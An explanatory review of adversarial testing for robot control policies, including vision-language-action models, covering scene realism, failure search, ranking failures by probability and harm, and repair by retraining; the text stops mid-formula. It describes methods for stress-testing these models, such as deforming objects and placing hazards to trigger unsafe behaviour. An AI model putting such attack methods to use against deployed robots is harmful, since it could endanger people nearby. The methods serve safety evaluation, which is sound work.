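# Realism and novelty in adversarial test scenes for robots

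## What counts as a realistic test scene, and why realism conflicts with breaking the policy

Adversarial testing means running a robot's control software in situations that a tester has chosen or altered to make it fail. Engineers do much of this in simulation, where failures do no physical damage, and often have language models write the scenes. They want to find weaknesses before the robot reaches a home or warehouse. A failure is useful only if it is relevant to the places where the robot will work, but the methods that are best at producing failures also tend to produce odd scenes.

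Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is told to put a mug in a cupboard, and it fails in all three scenes that a scene generator produces. In the first, the mug stands on a crowded counter among glasses, a bowl and a kettle, and the gripper closes on a glass. In the second, the mug hangs by its handle from the knob of the cupboard door and falls when the arm opens the door. In the third, the mug hovers above the counter with the kettle's spout passing through it, and the arm pushes it without effect. The test log records all three as failures, but the crowded counter could occur in most homes on any evening, the hanging mug might occur in a few, and the hovering mug is a fault in the generator.

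### From a written task to a simulated test

The software under test is a policy, a learned controller that turns the robot's camera images, joint readings and instructions into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on a model already trained on images and text. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes the inputs and outputs in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The policy receives images from one external camera and one wrist camera, the robot's joint readings, and a written instruction for each task. It returns seven numbers that set how the gripper moves, turns, and opens or closes.

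A simulator holds a three-dimensional model of the scene, computes how objects move under gravity and contact, and renders the images for the policy's cameras. A success check then tests whether the robot completed the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks, defines these checks in code. A pick counts as a success when the target object has risen and the gripper is touching it. For the mug, the code would test whether it rests inside the cupboard.

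*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene as a list of objects, each with a position and an orientation. Adding an instruction makes the scene a task, and choosing a robot, policy interface, camera, lighting and background makes the task runnable in a simulator. A tester can attack any of these parts, for example by moving a mug or dimming a lamp, so testers often use "scene" more broadly to mean the objects, layout, lighting, people and task together.

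*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from a written task to a verdict. A tester types a task such as "pick a fruit and place it on a plate". A language model works out what kind of room the task needs, which objects must be there and what must not be true at the start, since a fruit already on the plate would make the test pointless. The model then writes a batch of scene descriptions that meet these requirements but differ in style, type of fruit and extra furniture.

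Three agents turn each description into a room, all running on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and output text. A designer proposes changes, a critic scores them from 0 to 10 on criteria such as realism and layout, and an orchestrator accepts the result, starts another round or reverts to an earlier version. The agents build the walls first, then add furniture, wall and ceiling fittings, and finally the small objects on shelves and tables. For an object like a mug, the system generates a picture, reconstructs a 3D shape from it and uses a VLM to estimate its mass and friction. Cupboards with working doors come from a library, because text-to-3D methods do not yet make reliable hinges. The agents tend to place things at round coordinates and exact right angles, so the system adds random shifts of a centimetre or so to make the room look used.

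The agents may still propose physically impossible scenes. An optimiser moves overlapping objects just far enough apart to separate them, the simulator lets everything settle under gravity, and the program deletes whatever falls over or off its shelf. After the robot attempts the task, an evaluator agent measures distances and contacts in the final scene, checks rendered views if the measurements are inconclusive, and decides whether the fruit is on the plate.

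Pfaff and colleagues tried this on four pick-and-place tasks with 25 scenes each. The conventional motion-planning controller succeeded in 16 of the 100 scenes, and a version they had deliberately made worse succeeded in 12. The evaluator agreed with a human in 299 of 300 verdicts, which is good evidence for automatic success checks on tasks this simple. The comparison of the two controllers is weaker evidence. Even if the worse version succeeded only where the standard one did, they would differ on just four scenes, and all four would favor the same controller by chance about one time in eight.

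SceneSmith is designed to generate varied scenes. An adversarial tester adds a feedback loop, sending the outcome of each run back to the generator with a request for a scene more likely to cause a failure. The definition of "realistic" then becomes important, and the word has at least five meanings in this field.

### Five meanings of "realistic"

Physical validity means that the scene obeys physics: nothing floats, overlaps or moves without cause. Yang and colleagues test for it by running a new scene for 300 simulation steps under gravity. If any object shifts by more than about two centimetres, the program sends the language model a written error, for example that an apple fell off a plate, and the model revises its plan. A scene can make sense to a person and still fail this test, as when a bedroom has a bed, a wardrobe and a bedside table, but the lamp has sunk halfway into the table.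 Such faults are common. In the comparison by Pfaff and colleagues, between 8% and 61% of objects stayed stable in single rooms from earlier generators, against 96% in SceneSmith's. *ScIntBench* (2026), which scores how plausibly generated scenes behave when something interacts with them, instructs its judge to assess the physics separately from whether the robot completes its task.

A scene is visually realistic if its images resemble what the robot's cameras would record. The survey *3D Scene Generation* (2025) finds that generators based on images and video achieve this but struggle with hard physical constraints. For example, a video of a kitchen can look like film footage even though a mug slides through a solid shelf. A scene can also be physically valid without looking real. If a kitchen consists of flat grey shapes with the right weights and friction, a policy trained on real camera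 images may fail there because of the grey. That would be a simulator artefact, which is a failure caused by an error in the simulator.

Semantic plausibility is whether people would accept that a scene's objects and events could occur together in that place. Exposure probability is how often that kind of scene arises per episode of real use. *Prediction of Scene Plausibility* (2022) merges the two by defining plausibility as the probability of encountering a scene in the real world. A flying desk has a probability of zero, and a plate on a dining chair is possible but less probable. Because that probability is hard to measure, the paper approximates plausibility by the relative size of the altered object in the image. That size may track how odd the picture looks, but it doesn't measure how often such scenes occur.

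A scene can be plausible but rare. Anyone would accept a kitchen on moving day with thirty mugs on the floor, wrapped in newspaper, but a household sees that scene once in several years. Human ratings of realism reveal little about how common a scene is. In a study with 205 participants, SceneSmith's rooms won 92% of side-by-side comparisons for realism against earlier generators' rooms, but the participants were judging only which of two rooms looked more real.

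A scene is solvable if some policy could complete the task in it safely. An otherwise ordinary kitchen is unsolvable if the mug is twelve centimetres tall and the gap between the shelves where it must go is ten. Yang and colleagues use code to check that an object fits its container before they accept a task. Similarly, for self-driving cars, *SPHINX* (2026) excludes scenarios in which the tested car cannot avoid a collision. However, a good robot would stop and say that the mug doesn't fit, and a test set of only solvable scenes cannot be used to check whether a robot does this.

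Guru and colleagues keep a scene only if a planner with privileged access to the simulation completes the task. One of their tasks is solvable without being realistic in the other senses. Two upside-down mugs start in mid-air, one of them above a ball. The mugs drop, hiding the ball, and the robot must lift the mug covering it. The planner succeeds in every scene, while the best learned policies succeeded in 0.3%. Guru and colleagues point out that no openly released policy of the kind they tested has a memory, so these policies could have solved the task only by luck. The planner's success therefore proves that the arm can make the movement, but not that a controller with only the camera images could determine which movement to make.

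### Exposure times failure

Two of these ideas, exposure and failure, combine into a simple product. For scenes of kind *s*:

failures per episode from *s* = *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the exposure probability and *f*(*s*) is the probability that the real robot fails when it meets such a scene. If three in ten episodes involve a crowded counter and the arm fails in a fifth of those, it fails 60 times per thousand episodes. If a mug hangs from the cupboard knob in one episode out of 5,000 and the arm fails in nine-tenths of those, that causes about one failure per 5,500 episodes. The hovering mug causes none, even if the arm would always fail on it, because its exposure probability is zero. The product measures how often failures happen but not how severe they are, which is why hazard ratings in the car industry treat severity as a separate factor alongside exposure.

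If the kinds of scene don't overlap, adding the products over all of them gives the overall failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity as an expectation, the chance of observing a failure when disturbances come from a probability model of the environment. It names expert knowledge and data as sources for that model. The probability of a single kind of scene also depends on how finely someone sorts the scenes. "A crowded counter" is common, while "this counter with these six objects in these positions" has a probability close to zero.

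A simulator only estimates *f*(*s*). Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, treat each simulated result as a possibly biased prediction of the real one. They run a small number of scenes both in simulation and on hardware, then use the average difference to correct the average from a much larger set of simulations. This corrects the overall score but cannot confirm that any particular simulated failure would also happen on hardware. The method also assumes that the scenes are drawn at random from the distribution the tester cares about, so the tester has to define *p*(*s*) beforehand.

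Generated scenes are not necessarily representative of real homes. SceneSmith's 16% is an average over rooms that a language model described. If the model includes fruit bowls more often than they appear in real homes, scenes with fruit bowls count too much in the score.

### Why the search drifts towards strange scenes

A program that searches only for failures will raise the simulated failure rate with any scene the simulator permits, however unlikely, because its objective does not include *p*(*s*). A learned policy usually does best in scenes close to its demonstrations. Because people record those demonstrations in real rooms, the data contains mostly common arrangements and few rare ones. The search therefore moves toward arrangements the data barely covers, often because they are rare in real life too. Strange arrangements also vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Of all the ways to place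 thirty objects in a kitchen, only a tiny fraction look like a kitchen that someone uses.

This problem is well known in research on self-driving cars. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reviews adversaries that learn by trial and error to make a car fail, and reports that they move erratically or break basic traffic rules unless designers design the reward very carefully. *RCG* (2025) found that methods that optimise directly for danger produced more extreme scenarios than its own method, which draws on real crashes. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), says the central challenge of scenario search is to balance exposing failures against keeping to situations that could occur.

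Some scenes, though, are common in real life but rare in the training data, and these are the most useful to find. Clutter is the best-documented example. Guru and colleagues tested five policies fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations. In a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only about 18% had four or more objects close to the target, which is sparse compared with a typical kitchen counter. Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more distracting objects near the target as with none. *LENS* (2026) reports that the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, also fell, from 0.85 to 0.5, after testers added extra copies of the target object to LIBERO scenes.

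Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies failed because of their shared training data, since quite different designs failed in much the same scenes. That is plausible but probably incomplete. They also tested a modular planning system, which is not a learned end-to-end policy, and it too got considerably worse in clutter, so some of the difficulty must come from the scenes themselves.

Engineers have taken four broad approaches to this conflict. Some search for any physically possible failure and consider its relevance later, which Corso and colleagues call falsification. Others rank failures by how probable their scenes are. A third group filters the scenes. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps a hazardous layout only if it stays stable for 30 seconds when untouched, the intended action triggers the hazard, and all five volunteers find the layout plausible.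 The fourth group starts from real places and records, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does by building simulated scenes from video. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can estimate *p*(*s*) well enough to rank scenes by it, and whether a person or a model can reject unrealistic scenes without also discarding real dangers. They also disagree about whether past recordings contain the failures that will occur in the future, and whether a failure in a bizarre scene reveals a weakness that would also appear in an ordinary one.

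## The case for finding failures first, within physical limits

Falsification means looking for failures first and judging their relevance later. The argument for it begins with the fact that testers would need a list of scenes to rank them by probability, and nobody can write that list for a robot that will work in thousands of kitchens. Similarly, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLAMotor* that no training dataset can cover the variety of real scenes, objects and instructions.

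Rare scenes also add up. If a thousand kinds of scene each arise once in 10,000 episodes, and no two arise together, then one episode in ten contains one of them. A tester who ignores each kind because it is rare therefore ignores a tenth of the robot's episodes. It also matters that a team finds failures before judging their relevance, because it can discard an irrelevant failure later but can't examine one that its search excluded.

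A failure may also reveal a defect that affects other scenes. Suppose the arm drops the mug hanging from the cupboard knob because the policy never checks whether the gripper is holding anything. Few people hang mugs there, but the same policy would also fail with a wet mug or a heavy one. Liao and colleagues note that many failing tests stem from the same defect. They treat this as a nuisance because near-duplicate tests waste time, but it also means that one unusual scene can reveal a defect that causes failures in several ordinary ones.

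The argument is most persuasive for small changes. If a policy lifts a bottle nine times out of ten but usually drops one of slightly different shape, its success depended on a detail that its developers didn't know about. This is true whether a search program or a customer found the second bottle. Software engineering offers some evidence that how a bug was found is a poor guide to its importance. Fuzzers are programs that try to break other software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) examined bugs that fuzzers had found in compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs. Those bugs appeared to have at least as much impact as bugs that users reported because their own code was affected. The impact was small, though. Almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed the compiled code of real applications,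 but they affected very few functions and caused few test failures.

### How Geometric Red-Teaming works

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, apply this approach to the shapes of objects. They start with an object that a policy handles well and search for altered versions, which they call CrashShapes, that make it fail. Let *M* be the original object, *θ* a description of how to deform it, and *D*(*M*, *θ*) the resulting shape. If *J* is the success of policy *π* in simulation, the task is to

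minimise *J*(*π*, *D*(*M*, *θ*)) over *θ*, subject to *D*(*M*, *θ*) ∈ *G*(*M*)

Here *G*(*M*) is the set of permitted deformations of the object, which should all be physically plausible. *J* doesn't reward realism, so realism depends entirely on *G*. In practice, the way the program deforms a shape determines what *G* contains. Goel and colleagues don't define it with a catalogue of real objects.

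A computer model of an object's surface is a mesh of small triangles. The method moves some of the triangles' corners, called handle points, and keeps others, called anchor points, in place. Without anchor points, the program could move the handle points by sliding the whole object sideways. On a bowl, the handle points might lie around the rim and the anchor points on the base, so the rim could widen while the base stayed flat.

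Moving the handle points alone would pull spikes out of the surface. The program therefore gives each triangle a 3×3 matrix, called its Jacobian, which records how that triangle stretches and turns. It then finds the corner positions that minimise

(disagreement with the matrices)² + *λ* × (distance of the anchor points from their places)²

where *λ* sets how firmly the anchors hold. The program adjusts the matrices in small steps until the solution also brings the handle points to their targets. Because neighbouring triangles share corners, the change spreads across the surface as a smooth bend.

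Either a person or a VLM chooses the handle points. In the automatic version, Goel and colleagues give ChatGPT-4o four views of the object with numbered points on its surface, and the coordinates of those points. They first prompt it to group the points and describe the changes each group would allow. For a bowl, the suggested changes were widening or narrowing the rim, altering the side profile, and changing the height or depth.

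A second prompt has the model rank these groups by two objectives, in order of priority: similar objects should exist in the real world, and the points should offer a good way to attack a grasping policy. The prompt also calls for "pareto-optimality", which means preferring a group that no other group beats on both objectives. The model therefore weighs plausibility and likely damage together, but it does so before the search has settled how far, or in which direction, to push the points. The method has no later step in which a model or a person scores the finished shape.

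The search uses only success rates, so it works on any policy that runs in the simulator. It keeps a population of ten candidate deformations. In each round, it picks half of each candidate's handle points at random, shifts them slightly, builds the new shape and runs the policy on it many times from varied starting positions. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to refill the population. Changing only some of the points preserves whatever already made a shape difficult. Ten rounds take half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

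In the constrained variant, the user also limits the average distance that the handle points may move. If a candidate exceeds the limit, the program scales all its movements down by the same factor. For example, if the limit is 3 millimetres and the average movement is 6, the program halves every movement without changing its direction.

Goel and colleagues also tried a more direct way to keep shapes plausible. The earlier mesh-editing method that supplied their deformation technique has a second stage, in which an image-generating model adjusts the shape to look more natural. On 15 everyday objects, adding this stage made almost no visible difference and raised the time per object from 22 seconds to 10 minutes. On a USB plug, it made the shape less realistic by distorting the metal connector, even though a dense set of anchor points was supposed to hold that part in place. The average deviation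 there was more than 60 times as large as without it.

This is probably because the model's training pictures included few USB plugs. ChatGPT-4o also chose poor handle points on USB connectors and similar manufactured parts, and Goel and colleagues suggest the same explanation. A learned sense of what looks normal is therefore least reliable for specialised objects, which many industrial robots handle all day.

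### Results in simulation and on hardware

The grasping tests used Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images, on 22 household objects. The robot had to lift each object and hold it through a sideways shake. With points chosen by the VLM, success fell by an average of 76.3%. This is a relative drop, so a policy with an 80% success rate on the original object would fall to about 19% on the altered one. The constrained variant still reduced success by 58.3%, which would leave that policy at about 33%.

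These averages somewhat overstate the damage, because each object's figure is the worst result from the whole search. If a policy's true success rate were 80% on each of a hundred shapes, and each shape were tested 64 times, the lowest measured rate would be about 67%. Chance could therefore account for a relative drop of about one-sixth, but not three-quarters.

Even when the program picked handle points without the VLM and moved them at random, about a hundred tries were enough to find a shape that cut the policy's success by 63.3%. This supports the case for falsification, since a weakness found so easily is unlikely to be limited to one unusual shape.

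Results on the other tasks were similar, although the best way to choose points varied. For a policy that opened drawers, points chosen by hand cut performance by 98.9%, while points chosen by the VLM cut it by 61.9%. For a policy that inserted plugs using only position readings, the drops were 74% and 67.4%. A second plug policy, which also received a 3D scan, did worse with the VLM's points than with those chosen by hand. With the displacement limit, the drops on these three tests ranged from 43.4% to 60.9%.

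The team then printed some of the shapes in plastic and tried them on robot arms. In 40 trials per shape, plug insertion success fell from 90% to 22.5% with one altered plug and to 55% with another. In 20 grasping trials per object, success fell from 80% to 30% with an altered mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver. Even with so few trials, drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that these four failures were not simulator artefacts, though Goel and colleagues caution against assuming the same for other tasks and objects.

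Goel and colleagues also retrained the plug policy in simulation, once for each altered plug, with the ordinary plug included in the training. The table gives their reported success rates.

| Plug | Simulation, before and after retraining | Hardware, before and after retraining | Ordinary plug after retraining (simulation, hardware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% before | 90% before | see rows below |
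| First altered plug | 25%, then 87.8% | 22.5%, then 90% | 87.5%, 85% |
| Second altered plug | 45%, then 93.8% | 55%, then 82.5% | 96%, 95% |

The recovery also shows that the altered plugs could be inserted, since a policy of the same design learned to do it. There is no equivalent evidence for the bottle and the screwdriver. The arm lifted them in 6 and 7 of 20 trials respectively, so a grasp was possible, but a better policy might not have lifted them much more often.

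Goel and colleagues say that retraining did not reduce performance on the ordinary plug, which is true for the second altered plug but probably not for the first. After retraining on the first, success on the ordinary plug fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation. With 128 trials per figure, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. The drop on hardware, from 90% to 85%, was two trials out of 40 and could easily be noise.

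### Other ways to limit the search

The permitted scenes can be much less unusual than ones with deformed objects. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tests VLAs on picking up a single object from a table in simulation. Each scene contains one of seven items, such as an apple, a sponge or a drinks can. The search may change only which item it is, where it lies and how it is turned, so all the scenes are ordinary.

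Their generator learns where the failures are as it goes. It starts with scenes as different as possible from those already tried. Once it has seen both successes and failures, it trains a surrogate, a small and fast model that predicts from the item, position and orientation whether the policy will fail. One version sorts new candidates by how much they differ from earlier tests and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. Another scores each candidate as

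*α* × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − *α*) × (distance from earlier tests)

where *α* rises from 0 to 0.85 during the run, so that the search explores first and concentrates on likely failures later.

GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, failed 35.6% of the time in random scenes and 65.3% of the time in scenes from the best version of the generator. The failure rate also rose for two other VLAs, from 36.7% to 60% for EO-1 and from 54% to 73.7% for π0. A fourth, OpenVLA, failed about 95% of the time even in random scenes, so a guided search could barely raise the rate. Choosing varied scenes without the surrogate raised the failure rate by no more than 1.5 points for any of the four. Almost all of the gain therefore came from predicting failures, which works only if failures cluster in parts of the table or around particular items.

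The drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate that Kanwal and colleagues describe comes from the choice of scenes, since the policy was the same in both conditions. If a robot in use met these items in evenly spread positions, 64.4% would be the better estimate of how often it succeeds. The lower figure measures how well the generator finds failures.

Another option is to add one object to a working scene. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place an object that could be hazardous or easily damaged where the robot is likely to encounter it. They then adjust its position, rejecting placements that break the simulation's physics and aiming to keep the original task possible. Across six VLAs, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% to 95.5%. The more capable VLAs often had higher rates, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better may make unsafe behaviour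 more likely. In a small test on real robot arms, with ten trials per task, the rates were above 80%.

The same team took scenes tuned against one VLA and tested them on the other five. The scenes triggered unsafe behaviour in 38% to 69% of trials, depending on the pair of models. This supports the claim that an adversarial scene reveals a general defect, because if the search had only exploited the quirks of one network, the scenes should have had little effect on the others.

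Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the strictest definition of a permitted scene in *Where World Models Break*. They test world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after a robot acts, so that a planner can compare possible actions. Their search for failures may use only inputs that the environment accepts through its ordinary controls. In PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal, the inputs are the starting positions of the agent and block and the position of the goal. The search cannot alter pixels or place objects in impossible states.

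The program could try 64 of the 12,016 valid inputs in each run. It found an input whose error exceeded a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a standard optimisation method and 10.9% for random choice. Chance could explain its advantage over the standard method but not its advantage over random choice.

Falsification needs to check the failures it finds, because a search that keeps the worst of many noisy results will select some bad luck along with the real failures. Shi and colleagues add this check by rerunning the selected inputs with fresh random seeds. They also test the neighbours of each failure, moving one setting at a time to the next permitted value. On fresh seeds, errors for the selected inputs were only about a tenth higher than for the environment's default start. The neighbour test gave a clearer result, with errors around the worst inputs averaging about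 twice those around ordinary ones.

The neighbour test helps show whether a failure is relevant. A failure that occurs only in one exact arrangement of objects will almost never recur. If it still occurs when the mug moves by a centimetre or the light changes slightly, a robot could plausibly encounter one of the scenes that cause it.

### Possible scenes and actual scenes

A scene can satisfy all of these limits and still rarely or never occur. As Shi and colleagues write, "Validity does not imply prevalence." In terms of the product *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*), a search within a permitted set finds scenes with a high simulated estimate of *f*(*s*) but guarantees at most that *p*(*s*) is above zero. The set can include both a bottle found in one in ten homes and a bottle that no factory has ever made.

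Goel and colleagues call their altered objects, such as the plugs, plausible, and they measure how far each shape departs from the original by how much more irregular its surface is. In grasping, the displacement limit cut the typical increase in irregularity from 0.041 to 0.002, so those shapes were very close to the originals by this measure. The measure is a reasonable check against mangled geometry, but it doesn't test whether anyone sells such an object. Comparing the shapes with a few hundred real bottles and plugs would test that more directly.

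Limits on the search also imply a judgement about probability, even if it is unstated. Someone who caps the movement of handle points at a few millimetres has decided that larger variations don't matter, and someone who allows only seven items on a table has given every other item a probability of zero. Falsification still requires an estimate of *p*(*s*), but a yes or no instead of a graded one. That is easier to defend when data are poor, but it treats a crowded counter and a hanging mug the same.

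The claim that any failure reveals a defect also applies mainly to solvable scenes, and a scene can stay within physical limits and still be unsolvable. Solvability has to be checked separately, for example by excluding unavoidable collisions in driving research or by retraining successfully on the altered plugs.

Some methods push the search further towards unusual scenes. Liao and colleagues choose tests far from the policy's training data. Of their 1,200 tests on three VLAs, 1,108 ended in failure. This is an efficient way to find gaps in the training data, but it doesn't distinguish gaps that matter in kitchens from those that don't.

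### Whether cheap repair makes frequency unimportant

Supporters of falsification can reply that frequency matters only if repairs are expensive. Suppose a fleet of robots will run *N* episodes, a repair lowers the probability of failure in scenes of kind *s* by *Δf*, and each failure costs *h*. The repair is worth its cost *c* when

*N* × *p*(*s*) × *Δf* × *h* > *c*

The scene with the mug on the cupboard knob occurs once in 5,000 episodes. If a repair lowers the failure rate there from 90% to 10%, it prevents 160 failures over a million episodes. At $5 per broken mug, the repair is worth up to $800. If a repair costs a few dollars of computing time, the team can fix nearly everything it finds without estimating *p*(*s*) carefully.

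Recent work strengthens this reply. In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent watches a VLA's failed attempts, finds the moment each went wrong and writes a program that completes the task from there. Successful runs of these programs become training examples, and no human has to correct the robot. After retraining, π0's success rate rose from 79.4% to 87.8% on one set of ten simulated tasks and from 80.4% to 90.6% on another. On three tasks where it had never succeeded, it reached 30%.

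Liao and colleagues also used an agent to turn failures into training data. Their three VLAs passed 92 of 1,200 generated tests before retraining and 683 of 1,200 new ones afterward, a gain of about 49 percentage points. On a real arm, one of the VLAs went from 0 successes in 80 trials to 46, but that gain is hard to interpret because the original policy might have struggled on that arm even in easy scenes. *REDIRECT* (2026), which corrects bad habits in robot policies with small, targeted updates, raised average success in simulation from 68.2% to 90.3%. It also has a better comparison, against ordinary fine-tuning with the same training budget. On three real-robot tests, the repaired policies succeeded in 17, 18 and 15 of 20 trials, and the fine-tuned ones in 2, 9 and 5.

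Some attempts achieve less. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports that editing the weights of π0.5 raised its success rate on reworded instructions from 86.3% to 89.4% in one session and 88% in another. Three attempts to improve its recovery from failures produced no edit worth keeping. After the large gains Liao and colleagues achieved, the VLAs still failed 517 of the 1,200 new tests. The researchers attribute most of these failures to the VLAs' design or original training, citing jittery and erratic movements that extra examples could not fix.

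There is a further problem that would remain even if repairs were free. Fixing a compiler bug seldom makes the compiler worse at ordinary programs, but retraining a network can change its behaviour everywhere. Consider the first altered plug again. In simulation, retraining added 62.8 points of success on that plug and cost 8.5 points on the ordinary one. If a fraction *q* of the plugs in use have the altered shape and the rest are ordinary, the retrained policy is better overall only when

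62.8 × *q* > 8.5 × (1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above about 12%. If one plug in a hundred has that shape, the repair makes the robot worse at its job. The second altered plug had no such cost, so retraining on it was worthwhile at any frequency. A team can't tell which case it is in without measuring performance on ordinary objects, and if there is a loss, it needs an estimate of *p*(*s*) after all.

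Other remedies also reduce unsafe behaviour but make the robot less successful in harmless scenes. Zhang and colleagues built a guard that monitors a VLA's internal signals and stops the robot when it detects danger. On tasks from its training, the guard cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% and lowered success in harmless scenes by about 4 points. On new tasks, success in harmless scenes fell by 10 points.

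Repair also still takes a lot of time and labour when it requires work on physical robots. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) describes collecting robot demonstrations as prohibitive in time and effort, because people must set up each variation of a scene by hand. It recommends focusing limited data collection on the factors that affect performance most, such as table height or camera position. Teng and colleagues' automated method reduces the human labour, but they have shown it only in simulation. On hardware, each attempt at a repair would require resetting the scene and replaying the robot's movements up to the point of failure.

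A guided search can easily produce more failures than a team can handle. The best generator that Kanwal and colleagues tried on GR00T-N1.6 found about 130 failures in 200 tests. Removing near-duplicates and failures that don't recur with fresh seeds would shorten the list. But if the team can make only ten repairs on real robots, it must still choose among the remaining failures, so it needs to know which ones its robots are most likely to meet.

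## The case for ranking failures by their probability

A team that can afford ten repairs will want the ten that prevent the most harm once its robots are at work. Supporters of ranking start from this aim. They hold that testing exists to reduce failures in use, so a failure matters in proportion to how often its scene arises, how often the robot fails there and how much damage each failure does. For scenes of kind *s*, the team ranks by

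*p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

which is the earlier product of exposure and failure multiplied by *h*, the average harm per failure, in money or some other unit that applies to every scene.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the main reason for including probability in the search itself. In many settings, a tester who can freely choose the circumstances can nearly always produce a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash, or someone in a kitchen can snatch the mug out of the robot's gripper. Developers learn little from such failures. A search that must also keep events probable will tend to find likelier failures instead.

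Ranking can also account for the way rare scenes add up, because a team can rank scenes in groups. If a thousand rare scenes all cause failures because the policy never checks its grip, the team can add their products and rank the defect by the total. The team has to diagnose each failure first, which takes work.

### Three scenes in three orders

Suppose a robot puts mugs away and a search has found three scenes in which it fails. In scene A, the mug's handle faces the wall. In scene B, someone has balanced the mug upside down on a bottle. In scene C, a full kettle stands against the mug.

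| Scene | *p* | *f* | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Cost per failure | Cost per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: handle faces the wall | 0.02 | 0.2 | 400 | $1 | $400 |
| B: mug balanced on a bottle | 0.000001 | 0.95 | about 0.1 | $10 | about $1 |
| C: kettle against the mug | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 40 | $50 | $2,000 |

A worst-case search ranks the scenes by *f* alone, which gives the order B, C, A. Ranking them by expected failures gives A, C, B. A team that followed the worst-case order would start with a repair that prevents at most one failure per million episodes, while scene A continued to cause 4,000.

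The second ranking depends on the estimates of *p*. If the customers drink more tea than the team assumed, kettles might stand against mugs twenty times as often. Then *p* for scene C would be 0.01, and the scene would move to first place with 800 failures per 100,000 episodes. Scene C would come first if the team had underestimated its *p* by anything more than a factor of ten.

Harm can change the order again, even when the probabilities are right. If a failure in scene A costs a dollar of someone's time and a failure in scene C spills hot water, the order under the original figures is C, A, B. Scene B would come first only if each of its failures cost more than about $21,000, which is conceivable if the falling bottle could injure someone.

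### Searching for the most likely failure

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three aims that a tester might have: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability that some failure will occur. Falsification has the first aim. Adaptive stress testing has the second, and Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state it as

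maximise *P*(*x*₀, *a*₀, …, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ, subject to *x*ₜ ∈ *E*

Here *x*ᵢ is the state of the simulation at step *i*, including the robot and its surroundings. The term *a*ᵢ is what the environment does at that step, such as a person's movement, a shove or an error in a sensor reading. *P* is the probability of the whole sequence under the simulator's model of the world, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures. The search chooses only the environment's actions, and the robot responds as it normally would.

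The usual way to solve this is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. In Lee and colleagues' method, the program acts as the adversary. At each step before the run ends, it receives log *p*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. It receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the "miss distance", a measure of how far the run was from failing.

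Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run gets the highest total. With a large enough gap between bonus and penalty, the adversary learns to cause a failure first and then to look for a more probable one. The miss distance helps early on, before the adversary has found any failure, because it indicates whether the adversary is getting closer to one.

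Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They looked for the most likely encounters in which two planes came dangerously close, which Koren and colleagues define as within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The team had the software only as a compiled program and couldn't inspect its internal state, so the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the seeds reproduced the encounter, so the developers could study it.

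A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely failure that occurs in one but not the other. It would suit the retraining problem, where fixing a policy's failure on one plug made it worse at another. A team could search for the most probable scene that the old policy handles and the new one doesn't.

Koren and colleagues point out that no failure can be more probable than the most likely one, which sets an upper limit. But this limit applies to each sequence separately and is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a million, the overall rate would be two in a million with one other equally likely sequence, or about one in ten with a hundred thousand others.

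The method has other weaknesses that matter for robots in homes. Koren and colleagues caution that it needs accurate models of every person and object that acts in the scene, and that the search may return a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones. It also ignores harm, because once a sequence counts as a failure, the adversary tries only to make it more probable. Of the three mug scenes, it would return scene A, so the team would not learn about the kettle.

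### Drawing failures in proportion to their probability

One answer to that problem is to collect many failures at once. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that the single worst or single likeliest failure gives an incomplete picture of a system, and that a policy retrained on a narrow set of failures will overfit to them. Their method draws environments at random, with

probability of drawing *φ* ∝ *p*₀(*φ*) × exp(−[*J*\* − *J*(*θ*, *φ*)]₊)

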